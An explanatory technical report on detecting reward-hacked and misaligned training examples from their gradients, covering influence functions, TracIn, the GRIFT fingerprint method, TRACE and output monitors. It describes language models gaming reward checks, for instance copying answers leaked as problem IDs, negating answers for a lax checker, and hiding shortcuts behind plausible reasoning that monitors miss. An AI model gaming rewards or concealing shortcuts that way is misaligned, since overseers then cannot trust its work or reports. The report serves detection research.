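# Detecting Reward-Hacked and Misaligned Training Examples from Their Gradients

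## What is a training example's gradient, and why might it show what the text hides?

Gradient-based detection methods evaluate a training example by how it would change a language model, whereas ordinary filters evaluate its text. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, billions of them in larger models. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples in the dataset, so that the model's output moves closer to what the examples contain. A standard calculation gives the change in the weights that any single example would produce on its own. The example's gradient is that change, up to sign and scale.

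Statisticians worked out much of the underlying mathematics for small models in the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern image classifiers, mostly to explain odd predictions and find errors in datasets. Since 2024, safety researchers have used the same methods on language models to look for examples that teach a model to cheat, behave harmfully or stop refusing dangerous requests.

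In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) start from the finding that fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can weaken the model's safety even when no example in the data looks harmful. A filter that reads the examples then has little evidence to use. They argue that searching for the responsible examples requires a signal that reflects how each one changes the model.

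### Cheating and harm that the text does not show

The text of a training example can mislead in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes as training on tasks whose outcomes a program can evaluate, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought) and then an answer. An automatic check accepts or rejects the attempt based only on the answer, and training makes accepted attempts more likely.

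That leaves room for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through a flaw in the reward or the task, without doing what the designers intended. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a gap between a proxy reward, which training maximises, and the true reward, which is often unavailable. The flaw can be in the prompt, such as a leaked answer, or in the checker, such as an incomplete test suite. In one of the paper's setups, the correct answer to each maths problem appears in the prompt disguised as a problem ID. In another, the checker accepts any negative number, and a trained model works through a counting problem normally, reaches 115,200 and puts a minus sign in front of it.

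Reward hacking is explicit when the chain of thought mentions the shortcut, and a careful reader can catch it. Implicit reward hacking is harder to detect because the reasoning looks plausible and leaves the shortcut out. With the disguised ID, for example, the model may introduce a small error into its derivation so that it ends at the planted number. For an output-based monitor, which judges only what the model writes and is usually another language model, there is then little to distinguish the response from honest work. Wang and colleagues can label such cases because they planted the loophole themselves. They swap in a wrong ID and check whether the model still finds the right answer. This test requires knowing where the loophole is.

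A training example's text can also hide its potential to cause emergent misalignment, which *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes as narrow fine-tuning that leads to broad, though uneven, misalignment. In the standard case, from Betley and colleagues (2025), a model trained on insecure code afterwards gives malicious advice on questions unrelated to programming. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes this from a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to drop its refusals, because an emergently misaligned model may still refuse directly harmful requests. A competent reviewer could spot the security holes in the training data but could not tell from the code that training on it changes what the model says about power or human life.

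### Loss, gradient and step

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on an example measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that actually follows. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, it is

$$L(y \mid x;\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

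where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. A token to which the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the sum. One at probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6.

Now change one weight slightly and see how much the loss moves. The ratio of the two changes is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The list of all these derivatives, one for each weight, is the per-example gradient, written $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ for an example $z$. Read as an arrow in the space of weights, it points in the direction that would raise the loss on $z$ most quickly, and its length gives the steepness. Training wants the loss to fall, so it steps the opposite way:

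$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

The step size $\eta$, or learning rate, is small; Reddy and colleagues use 0.0001 in their fine-tuning runs. In practice, training averages the gradients of a batch of examples before each step, so each example contributes one term to the average.

In the simplest form of RLVR, the update for a sampled response is the gradient of that response's loss, multiplied by a number that depends on how its reward compares with the average. A hack with an above-average reward therefore moves the weights in the same direction as fine-tuning on its text would. This is why the gradient of an ordinary language-modelling loss can be informative about reinforcement learning.

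Gradients differ from activations, which are the internal values a model computes while it processes a text. For a typical layer, the gradient is a sum over tokens of the activations coming into the layer, each multiplied by an error signal that flows back from the loss. So the gradient contains information about the activations, but it also shows which weights would have to change to make the model more likely to produce this response, which the activations alone don't show.

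### What a step on one example does to another

Suppose the model takes one step on example $z$. What happens to its loss on some other example $z'$? For a small step, the loss on $z'$ changes by roughly its own gradient times the movement of the weights:

$$L(z',\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx L(z',\theta) + \nabla L(z',\theta)\cdot(\theta_{\text{new}}-\theta).$$

The dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The movement of the weights is $-\eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$, and putting that in gives

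$$L(z',\theta_{\text{new}}) - L(z',\theta) \approx -\eta\;\nabla L(z',\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta).$$

If the dot product is positive, training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$. If it is zero, the loss on $z'$ stays the same, and if it is negative, the loss rises. Suppose $z'$ is a harmful answer. A training example with a large positive dot product makes that answer more likely, whatever the example is about, because the formula doesn't directly measure how similar the two texts are.

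Gradient similarity is either this dot product or the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine ignores how strongly each example would change the model and measures only how closely the directions of the two changes match.

The approximation drops terms of order $\eta^2$ and assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which rescales each weight's step using the history of its gradients. The weights then no longer move by $-\eta$ times the raw gradient, so the formula needs adjusting. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, tested the approximation on a network of 240,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at each update for 100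 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good support for the approximation over single steps in a small network, but little evidence that it holds over thousands of steps in a model many thousands of times larger.

### Influence functions and TracIn

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to some behaviour of the model. The estimate for one example is its influence score. Most work uses one of two formulas, which measure slightly different things.

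Influence functions start from the finished model. Koh and Liang ask how the loss on a test example would change if the training example $z$ had counted for slightly more in training. Their answer is

$$I(z,z') = -\,\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the trained weights and $H$, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative value means that more of $z$ would lower the loss on $z'$. Removing $z$ from a dataset of $n$ examples amounts to reducing its weight by $1/n$, so the predicted effect of removal is $-I(z,z')/n$, with no retraining. (Papers differ on the sign. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score marks an example whose removal should make the model less confident in its prediction.)

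The new term is the inverse Hessian. The Hessian describes the curvature of the total training loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. In directions where it rises sharply, moving the weights would worsen the fit to many other examples, an effect Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. Multiplying a gradient by the inverse Hessian shrinks its components in high-curvature directions and enlarges those in low-curvature directions. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, two gradients of equal length, one along each direction, would move the final weights by amounts that differ a hundredfold.

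The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped and that training has reached its single lowest point. A neural network's loss does not have this shape, and training usually stops early, though Koh and Liang found the scores still useful when they relaxed these conditions. The calculation is also too large for a language model. With $p$ weights, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, so researchers use approximations. The crudest, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Influence*, replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which reduces the formula to the dot product of the previous section. They describe its results as mixed.

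TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, does without the Hessian from the start. It follows the training run and adds up, over every step that used $z$, how much the loss on $z'$ fell:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z',\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

In the idealised version, with one example per step and exact loss changes, the scores of all training examples add up to the total fall in loss on $z'$ over training. This does not hold in real training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumption of single-example batches and plain gradient descent unrealistic. Replaying every step would also take too much computation, so the practical version, TracInCP, computes the dot products at only a few checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and adds them up. This loses some accuracy because it leaves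 out the gradients between checkpoints, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

Dropping the Hessian can make harmful training examples look helpful. In Koh and Liang's test of a simple classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens, every training image of a seven seemed to help the model recognise a given seven when the inverse Hessian was left out, but many turned out to do harm when it was included. Reddy and colleagues still omit the correction, because throwing out the worst fifth of a dataset requires only a ranking, not accurate magnitudes.

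TracIn also has an advantage when the data contain near-copies. An influence function estimates the effect of deleting one example, and deleting one of fifty similar hacks may change almost nothing, even though the fifty together taught the model to hack. TracIn scores each one by the training steps that used it. Garima and colleagues add that TracInCP can also score an example that was never in the training data, by estimating the effect it would have had at the saved checkpoints. A filter that runs before training relies on this kind of estimate.

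### The same output, two different gradients

None of this yet explains how a gradient could separate honest work from a hack when the two look the same. A model small enough to compute by hand shows how it can happen. Let the model produce a score

$$s = a_1 w_1 x_1 + a_2 w_2 x_2$$

and turn it into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the label is 1. Path 1 carries the information that solves the task, $x_1$. Path 2 carries a leaked hint, $x_2$. Training adjusts only $w$, and $a$ stands for the rest of the model, which stays fixed. Take $w=(1,1)$, an input $(1,1)$ in which both task and hint are present, and the correct label 1.

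The model relies on the task path when $a=(2,\,0.1)$ and on the hint when $a=(0.1,\,2)$. In both cases $s=2.1$ and $p=0.89$, so a monitor that looks at the input and the output finds no difference. But the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$, which is $-(1-p)\,(a_1x_1,\,a_2x_2)$, differs between the two cases.

| | Relies on the task, $a=(2,\,0.1)$ | Relies on the hint, $a=(0.1,\,2)$ |
|---|---|---|
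| Probability of the correct label | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Gradient with respect to $w$ | (−0.218, −0.011) | (−0.011, −0.218) |
| Fall in loss on a task-only input (1, 0), per unit of $\eta$ | 0.052 | 0.0005 |
| Fall in loss on a hint-only input (0, 1), per unit of $\eta$ | 0.0005 | 0.052 |

The cosine between the two gradients is 0.10, so they are nearly perpendicular. The lower rows apply the first-order formula. In the model that relies on the hint, one step on this example lowers the loss on a hint-only input about 100 times as much as on a task-only input, so even though the example's answer is correct, training on it almost exclusively teaches the model to use the hint.

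The example's text stayed the same while $a$ changed. A gradient therefore depends on both the example and the model's current weights, so calling an example "bad" because of its gradient is a claim about a particular model at a particular moment. Garima and colleagues saw a mild version of this in an image classifier. They deliberately mislabelled a tenth of the training images and ranked all of them by self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. Mislabelled deer and frogs were relatively common at the top of the ranking at the 30th checkpoint, and trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned different classes at different times. Reddy and colleagues report a starker difference in a language model. A gradient signal linked insecure code to harmful answers in a fine-tuned Mistral model but was missing from the same model before fine-tuning.

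The toy model also shows how the method can fail. If $a=(1,1)$ and the reliance is in the trained weights instead, with $w=(2,\,0.1)$ in one model and $(0.1,\,2)$ in the other, the outputs again agree, but so do the gradients with respect to $w$, which are both (−0.109, −0.109). The difference would reappear in the gradient with respect to $a$, so it matters which weights the calculation covers. The factor $1-p$ also shrinks the gradient towards zero as the model becomes more certain of its answer, whether or not it is hacking, so only the gradient's direction remains informative. Finally, the toy model keeps task and hint on separate paths by construction, and only experiments can show whether a real network does anything similar.

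### From gradients to detectors

A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing a gradient for each of a million examples is impractical. Two techniques reduce each gradient to a short vector, which this report calls a gradient fingerprint.

The LoRA adapter was developed to fine-tune models with fewer resources. *LoRA* (2021) freezes the original weights and adds to each chosen weight matrix the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, the technique can cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000. Detection methods compute the gradient with respect to the adapter's weights because it is convenient.

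Random projection then multiplies what is left by a fixed matrix of random numbers to turn a very long vector into one of perhaps a thousand entries. On average over the random choice of matrix, this preserves the dot products that the methods rely on.

Papers report how well a detector works in two main ways. Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are bad, recall is the share of bad examples that the detector flags, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If 90 of 100 responses are hacks, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.95 on the hacks and 0 on the honest responses. AUC avoids choosing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. (The "AUC" in TRACE, the detector that Wang, Joshi and colleagues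 built, is something else, the area under a curve of reward against length of reasoning.)

The most direct way to use these gradients is to compare them with those of a reference set, a small collection of outputs already known to be bad or good. Reddy and colleagues score each training example by its gradient similarity to unsafe responses and remove the highest-scoring examples. This comparison follows directly from the first-order formula, but it requires knowing beforehand what the bad behaviour looks like.

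Looking for outliers requires no such knowledge. Mislabelled images tend to have high self-influence, since nothing else in the data supports the wrong label. In one image dataset, Garima and colleagues found more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the fifth of the data with the highest self-influence. But this method only works when the bad examples are unusual, so it fails if most of a model's successful answers are hacks, because the honest answers are then the outliers.

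Clustering groups gradients by similarity, and a person or a strong model then inspects a few members of each group to work out what they have in common. This can work when hacks are common, and nobody has to specify the loophole in advance. But it assumes that the groups differ mainly in whether their members are hacks, and they could instead differ in topic or difficulty. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to chains of thought from RLVR.

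## How does the Gradient Fingerprint method work?

Wang, Pham and colleagues call their method GRIFT, short for Gradient Fingerprint. It takes a batch of prompts and responses that a model produced at one checkpoint of an RLVR run, and it gives each response a score for how closely it resembles the reward hacks in that batch. It needs no labels for the individual responses, although a strong language model does read a few dozen of them. The steps are:

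1. Run the prompts and responses through the model and pick the five layers whose hidden states differ most from those of the layer before.
2. Attach LoRA adapters of rank 32 to the attention matrices in those layers.
3. For each response, compute the loss on its tokens given the prompt, and take the gradient of that loss with respect to the adapter weights.
4. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix, which leaves 1,024 numbers, and scale the result to length 1. This is the fingerprint.
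5. Divide the fingerprints into two groups with k-means clustering.
6. Have a strong model judge 16 responses from each group, and call the group with the larger share of honest ones "non-hacking".
7. Score every response by its distances from the two group centres.

The last three steps need a whole batch, so a response's score can change if the other responses change. Wang, Pham and colleagues ran the method on maths problems from the BigMath dataset and on programming tasks, both with a shortcut planted in the prompt. They also ran it on AR-LSAT, a dataset of multiple-choice logic puzzles from law school admission tests, where a lucky guess earns the reward even if the reasoning is wrong.

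### Choosing five layers

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, 36 of them in Qwen3-4B, one of the models in these experiments. Each layer takes in a list of a few thousand activations for the token, its hidden state, and passes on a revised one. To measure how much layer $\ell$ revises, GRIFT takes the cosine between the hidden states before and after it and averages over all tokens and responses:

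$$\bar s^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\cos\!\big(h^{(\ell-1)}_{i,t},\,h^{(\ell)}_{i,t}\big).$$

$N$ is the number of responses, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens that count in response $i$. The next step uses the five layers with the lowest averages.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule to trace harmful outputs back to training data. It kept only the layer with the lowest similarity, on the theory that hidden states there are most relevant to the task. The rule is a guess about which layer holds useful information. It uses no labels, and a layer can change every hidden state a great deal while changing those of honest and hacked responses in the same way.

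The case for the selection is therefore mostly empirical. Wang, Pham and colleagues compared F1 with and without it on AR-LSAT, at five checkpoints of Qwen3-4B.

| Training step | All layers | Five selected layers | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73.0 | 83.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 79.0 | 83.1 | 4.1 |
| 15 | 76.0 | 81.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 69.0 | 77.9 | 8.9 |
| 25 | 72.0 | 77.1 | 5.1 |

Selecting layers improves the result by between 4 and 10 points at every checkpoint, though with one model and 230 test problems, the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Discarding most of the gradient may help because gradients in the other layers vary mainly with topic and wording, which pulls the clusters towards those differences. Li and colleagues similarly argue that the effect of one example on weight gradients is spread so thinly over billions of weights that noise swamps it.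 They take gradients with respect to the hidden states instead, while GRIFT keeps weight gradients but uses fewer of them.

### What the adapter does to the gradient

An adapter changes the output of a weight matrix from $Wx$ to $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$. The matrix $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands them again to the size of the output. GRIFT sets $r=32$ and $\alpha=64$, so the factor in front is 2, and it disappears anyway when the fingerprint is scaled to unit length. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix, the chain rule gives

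$$\nabla_B L = \tfrac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \nabla_A L = \tfrac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G.$$

The usual initialization, which goes back to *LoRA*, fills $A$ with random numbers and sets $B$ to zero, so that a new adapter leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Hugging Face's widely used code does the same, according to *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026). *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) states as a lemma that, at the start of training, $\nabla_A L$ is zero because $B$ is zero, and $B$ receives the full gradient multiplied by a random matrix.

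Wang, Pham and colleagues do not specify whether GRIFT's adapters are already trained when it computes the gradients. If they are untrained, half of the adapter matrices contribute only zeros to the fingerprint. The paper's appendix hints at training, since it calls the LoRA matrices "learned" and gives a dropout rate of 0.1. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the adapter and has an effect only when the model runs in training mode. However, the appendix gives no data or schedule for such training. Wang, Pham and colleagues have released their code, and the values in $B$ when it computes the gradients would show whether the adapters are trained.

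Training the adapters before computing fingerprints might matter. An earlier method, *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), combined adapter gradients with random projection to choose useful training data for a given skill. It first trained the adapters for four epochs on a random 5% of the data, and the selection got worse without this warm-up. Trained adapters give gradients for both adapter matrices, but the fingerprint then also depends on what the warm-up examples taught. In a hacked training run, many of those examples could be hacks.

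Fresh adapters would not ruin the method. For two responses with full gradients $G_1$ and $G_2$, the dot product of their $B$-gradients is, apart from a constant,

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(G_1\,A^{\top}A\,G_2^{\top}\big).$$

Averaged over the random choice of $A$, the matrix $A^{\top}A$ is a multiple of the identity. For a common way of drawing $A$, Zhang and colleagues calculate this multiple as $r/(3d)$, where $r$ is the adapter's rank and $d$ is the number of inputs. The average dot product of two adapter gradients is therefore the dot product of the full gradients, scaled down. A fresh adapter acts as another random projection and keeps a small part of the gradient. According to *LoRA-FA* (2023), the average share of a gradient's squared length that it keeps is the rank divided by the number of dimensions, which is 1/128 for rank 32 and 4,096 inputs.

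GRIFT also covers only the attention matrices, which control how tokens use information from one another, and leaves out the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues measured how much gradient would reach a new adapter at each of 252 possible places. A single feed-forward matrix in layer 6 accounted for 14.7% to 18.2% of the total, while the attention matrices received relatively little. They used ordinary fine-tuning data, and a large gradient doesn't necessarily distinguish hacks from honest work. Still, in the toy model of the previous section, the gradient contained no trace of the hint when it was computed over the wrong weights, and GRIFT could miss a hack that showed up mainly in the feed-forward matrices for the same reason.

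### Projection to 1,024 numbers

If all four attention matrices in each selected layer are 4,096 by 4,096, the adapters on five layers have 5.2 million weights. The random projection reduces these to 1,024 numbers, about 4 kilobytes per response, so fingerprints for a million responses take up roughly 4 gigabytes.

Projecting each gradient down to 1,024 numbers adds some noise. For two gradients that are nearly perpendicular, the standard error of the projected cosine is about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.03, so a true cosine of 0.10 would typically come out between 0.07 and 0.13. Xia and colleagues keep 8,192 numbers, which reduces the error to about 0.01, but they rank individual examples against a handful of references. Clustering tolerates more noise because each centre averages over many responses.

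Scaling a gradient to unit length removes its size and keeps its direction. Xia and colleagues did this because their loss averages over the tokens of a response and longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so plain dot products favoured short examples. In GRIFT's data, size would not have helped much to distinguish hacked responses from honest ones. On the maths problems at step 5, the average gradient length was 0.23 for hacked responses and 0.24 for honest ones. On AR-LSAT, it was 0.33 for hacked responses and 0.25 for honest ones, but the standard deviation among the hacked responses was 0.45.

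With unit-length vectors, distance and cosine also become interchangeable, because

$$\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(g_1,g_2).$$

An algorithm that groups fingerprints by distance therefore groups responses by gradient similarity.

### Two clusters and a judge

K-means places two centres among the fingerprints and assigns each fingerprint to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and repeats the assignment until nothing changes. The outcome can depend on where the centres start, so Wang, Pham and colleagues ran it with four random seeds. They also tried other algorithms on the maths problems at step 10:

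| Clustering method | Number of clusters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 4 | 0.758 |
| Agglomerative | 4 | 0.754 |
| K-means | 2 | 0.750 |
| Spectral, with a distance-based similarity | 2 | 0.725 |
| K-means | 3 | 0.720 |
| K-means | 4 | 0.631 |
| HDBSCAN and two other spectral variants | not given | 0.565 |

They describe the differences as modest and chose k-means with two clusters for its simplicity. The differences are modest in the top three rows, which are within a point of each other, but they are larger further down. K-means scores 12 points lower with four clusters than with two. The three methods in the bottom row have exactly the same score, which suggests that they all failed in the same way, perhaps by putting nearly everything into one cluster.

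Two clusters can also be too few. When Wang, Pham and colleagues plotted the AR-LSAT fingerprints in two dimensions, they saw roughly two clusters at step 10 and three at step 25. K-means still had to divide the fingerprints into two groups, and the researchers attribute the lower F1 at later steps to this mismatch.

K-means would split a batch in two even if every response were honest, so the hacking and non-hacking labels have to come from outside the clustering. For each cluster, GRIFT picks the 16 responses that most clearly belong to it, meaning those closest to its centre relative to the other centre. GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model, marks each one as a hack, not a hack or unclear, without being told what the loophole is. The cluster with the larger share of "not a hack" verdicts becomes the non-hacking cluster.

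The judge only needs to get the order of the two clusters right, and Wang, Pham and colleagues could check this with the hint-swapping test described earlier, which they call the counterfactual test. On the programming tasks at step 150, the judge passed 100% of the responses from one cluster and none from the other. By the counterfactual test, the honest shares were 55% and 8.5%. So the judge was far too generous to the better cluster and still put the two in the right order, as it did at all nine checkpoints in the comparison. (Part of the gap may come from different samples, since the judge reads 16 responses and the test seems to cover the whole cluster.)

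The margin can be small, however. On the maths problems at step 20, the judge's figures were 55% and 31%. If those were its true rates and the 16 responses were random draws, the two clusters would tie or be ranked in the wrong order about one time in ten. A wrong order flips the label of every response in the batch.

### The score

Let $d_H$ be the squared distance from a fingerprint to the hacking centre and $d_N$ the squared distance to the non-hacking centre. The score compares the two on an exponential scale:

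$$s = \frac{e^{-d_H}}{e^{-d_H}+e^{-d_N}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{-d_H}$ gives

$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_N-d_H)}},$$

which is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, applied to the difference of the two squared distances. Take a response with $d_N=0.9$ and $d_H=0.5$. The difference is 0.4, $e^{-0.4}$ is 0.67, and the score is $1/1.67=0.60$. A response equally far from both centres scores 0.50, so a cut-off at 0.5 reproduces the k-means assignment.

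The score is useful for ranking responses, but a score of 0.60 does not mean a 60% chance of hacking. The squared distance between a unit-length fingerprint and a centre cannot exceed 4, so the score always stays between 0.018 and 0.982. If the two centres are close together, every response in the batch scores near 0.5.

Expanding the squares shows what it ranks by. With $g$ for the fingerprint and $c_H$ and $c_N$ for the centres,

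$$d_N-d_H = 2\,g\cdot(c_H-c_N) + \lVert c_N\rVert^2-\lVert c_H\rVert^2.$$

Only the first term depends on the response. It is the response's gradient similarity to the average hack minus its gradient similarity to the average honest response. A response therefore ranks high if, by the first-order formula of the previous section, a small training step on it would help the model produce the typical hacks in the batch more than the typical honest responses. This is approximate because the fingerprints cover only a few layers and every gradient has been rescaled. GRIFT builds these reference sets of hacks and honest responses from the batch itself, whereas other methods need someone to supply them.

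Wang, Pham and colleagues write in their introduction that a high score means non-hacking, but their formula gives high scores to responses near the hacking centre. Reimplementing the method with the wrong sign would turn an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1, or make data filtering keep the hacking responses and discard the non-hacking ones. The original code presumably uses the right sign, because 88% of the maths responses that GRIFT kept for further training passed the counterfactual test.

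### Cost

Wang, Pham and colleagues report run times of 2.82 minutes with adapters on the five selected layers, 10.20 minutes with adapters on all layers, and 120 minutes for a setting they call "full", which is apparently the gradient of all the weights without adapters. Adapters make the calculation about 12 times faster, and layer selection makes it a further 3.6 times faster. Much of the speedup probably comes from the projection, which needs one multiplication per weight for each of the 1,024 outputs. That is about four trillion multiplications per response for four billion weights, compared with about five billion for five million weights.

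They label these times as averages per sample, which is hard to believe. AR-LSAT responses run to about 430 words. Even allowing 1,000 tokens for prompt and response together, computing the gradient for a model with 4 billion weights takes about $6\times4\times10^{9}\times1000 = 2.4\times10^{13}$ operations, which a data-centre GPU can do in under a second. At 2.82 minutes each, the 440 maths test problems would take almost 21 hours, and filtering 10,000 training responses nearly 20 days. The times make more sense as totals for the whole AR-LSAT test set. Dividing by its 230 problems gives 0.7, 2.7 and 31 seconds per response, and filtering 10,000 responses with the selected layers would then take about two hours.

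The judge adds 32 calls to GPT-5.3 per clustering, regardless of batch size. An output-based monitor has to read every response, and Wang, Pham and colleagues decided against using GPT-5 as their comparison monitor because of the cost.

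## Does it catch reward hacking that output monitors miss?

GRIFT's developers report that it detects reward hacking far better than either a language model that reads the chain of thought or TRACE, which cuts the chain of thought short. Their experiments are fairly convincing evidence that gradient fingerprints contain information about hacking, but much weaker evidence that a good output monitor would miss the same hacks.

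### Three tests and two ways of labelling hacks

For the maths test, GRIFT's developers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on BigMath problems with the answer disguised as a problem ID. They held out 1,498 problems for validation and for detecting hacks. The programming test uses 2,297 problems from APPS, a collection of coding exercises with test cases, and the prompt contains a complete correct solution. In the version Wang and colleagues designed for TRACE, the prompt also includes instructions not to use the solution and to disclose any use of it.

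Nothing leaks in the AR-LSAT test, where Qwen3-4B trained on 1,000 of the puzzles and could earn the reward by guessing.

In the maths and programming tests, a response is labelled a hack if the model succeeds with the right hint but fails with a wrong one. Wang and colleagues call this stricter than removing the hint, presumably because a wrong hint can mislead a model that would have solved the problem without a hint.

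With this procedure, the hacks are, on average, responses to harder problems, because a model given a wrong hint fails mostly on problems it cannot solve. A detector that picked up only difficulty would therefore appear to detect hacking. Length is an unlikely explanation, since the two groups hardly differ in it. In the GRIFT experiments, hacked responses to the maths problems at step 5 averaged 299 words and honest ones 288. Difficulty remains a possible explanation, and a better check would compare the two groups only on problems that a model trained without hints solves about equally often.

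AR-LSAT has no hint to swap, so GPT-5 labels the responses. It checks the reasoning in each one against eight criteria, such as using only the stated rules and covering all the necessary cases, and labels the response a hack if it finds even one material error. By this standard, 226 of 258 responses were hacks at step 5. A model is very unlikely to have learned to exploit the answer format in five training steps, so many of these are probably just poor reasoning followed by a lucky choice.

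GPT-5 assigned the AR-LSAT labels by reading the text, which also limits what the test can show about output monitors. GPT-5 used as an output monitor would score close to perfectly, so GRIFT could at best approximate its judgments at lower cost.

### The two rivals

The chain-of-thought monitor is a prompted language model. It takes the question and the response, checks points such as whether the conclusion follows from valid reasoning and whether the answer relies on outside information, and labels the response as hacking, not hacking or unclear. The prompt does not describe the loophole. GRIFT's developers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for maths and AR-LSAT and the 32B version for code.

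TRACE assumes that a model hacks when the shortcut is easier than the task, so a hacking model should be able to give the rewarded answer long before its written reasoning reaches it. Wang and colleagues cut a chain of thought at several points, add the tags that end the reasoning and open the answer, and make the model answer immediately. For maths problems, they sample five answers at each cut and calculate the share that earns the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of this share plotted against the fraction of the reasoning kept.

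Suppose the cuts are at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning. An honest response might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, which gives an area of 0.28. A hack that takes the answer from the prompt might earn 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later cut, which gives 0.98. TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the model's average score before reinforcement learning. This assumes the model wasn't hacking yet.

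TRACE scored higher than output monitors in its own tests. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 close to 1.0, while the 72B monitor levelled off around 0.7. On code, TRACE reached about 0.6. The 32B monitor stayed below 0.1 because the model copied the solution and then wrote a sensible explanation of it. When only a quarter or half of the maths training examples had a loophole, TRACE still stayed above 0.8 once hacking appeared.

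The same experiments show when a monitor that reads the text can catch reward hacking. Wang and colleagues made some hints harder to use, for instance by writing 3×3+3 instead of 12. A model that exploits such a hint has to work it out in its chain of thought, where the 72B monitor could catch it, but the monitor failed on hints that the model could copy. Larger monitors did better in every case, although going from 14B to 72B helped little. Hacks by stronger models were harder to detect.

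They also used TRACE to look for unknown loopholes. They clustered responses by their scores and asked a language model what distinguished the clusters. The model correctly identified the problem ID, but the prompt had already mentioned that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so this is weak evidence that the method can find a loophole nobody suspects.

TRACE is a poor fit for AR-LSAT, which is multiple-choice. Wang and colleagues, who developed TRACE, found that models trained on multiple-choice questions rely less on their chain of thought, since they can guess from the options. An early correct answer is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. GRIFT outperforms TRACE on AR-LSAT partly because TRACE is being used outside its intended range.

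### The reported scores

| Test | GRIFT | TRACE | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.40 |
| APPS code | about 0.80 | about 0.60 | about 0.10 |
| BigMath, early steps | 0.77 at step 5, 0.76 at step 10 | at most 0.53 | at most 0.43 |

These F1 scores come from checkpoints where the model had begun to hack but was not yet doing so almost every time. This choice of checkpoints explains part of the difference from TRACE's own results. In the maths experiment where TRACE came close to 1.0, Wang and colleagues began scoring only after the hacking model's reward had overtaken an honestly trained model's.

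On BigMath, GRIFT's F1 then fell to 0.67 at step 15 and 0.16 at step 20, when about 92% of responses were hacks. The developers say this happens because k-means tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits the hacks between both clusters when few honest responses are left. They argue that detection matters less by then because the goal is to intervene early. This is reasonable for a team that watches a run from its first step. It is less reassuring for someone who receives a finished model or a dataset of unknown origin, because they don't know whether the share of hacks is in the range where GRIFT works.

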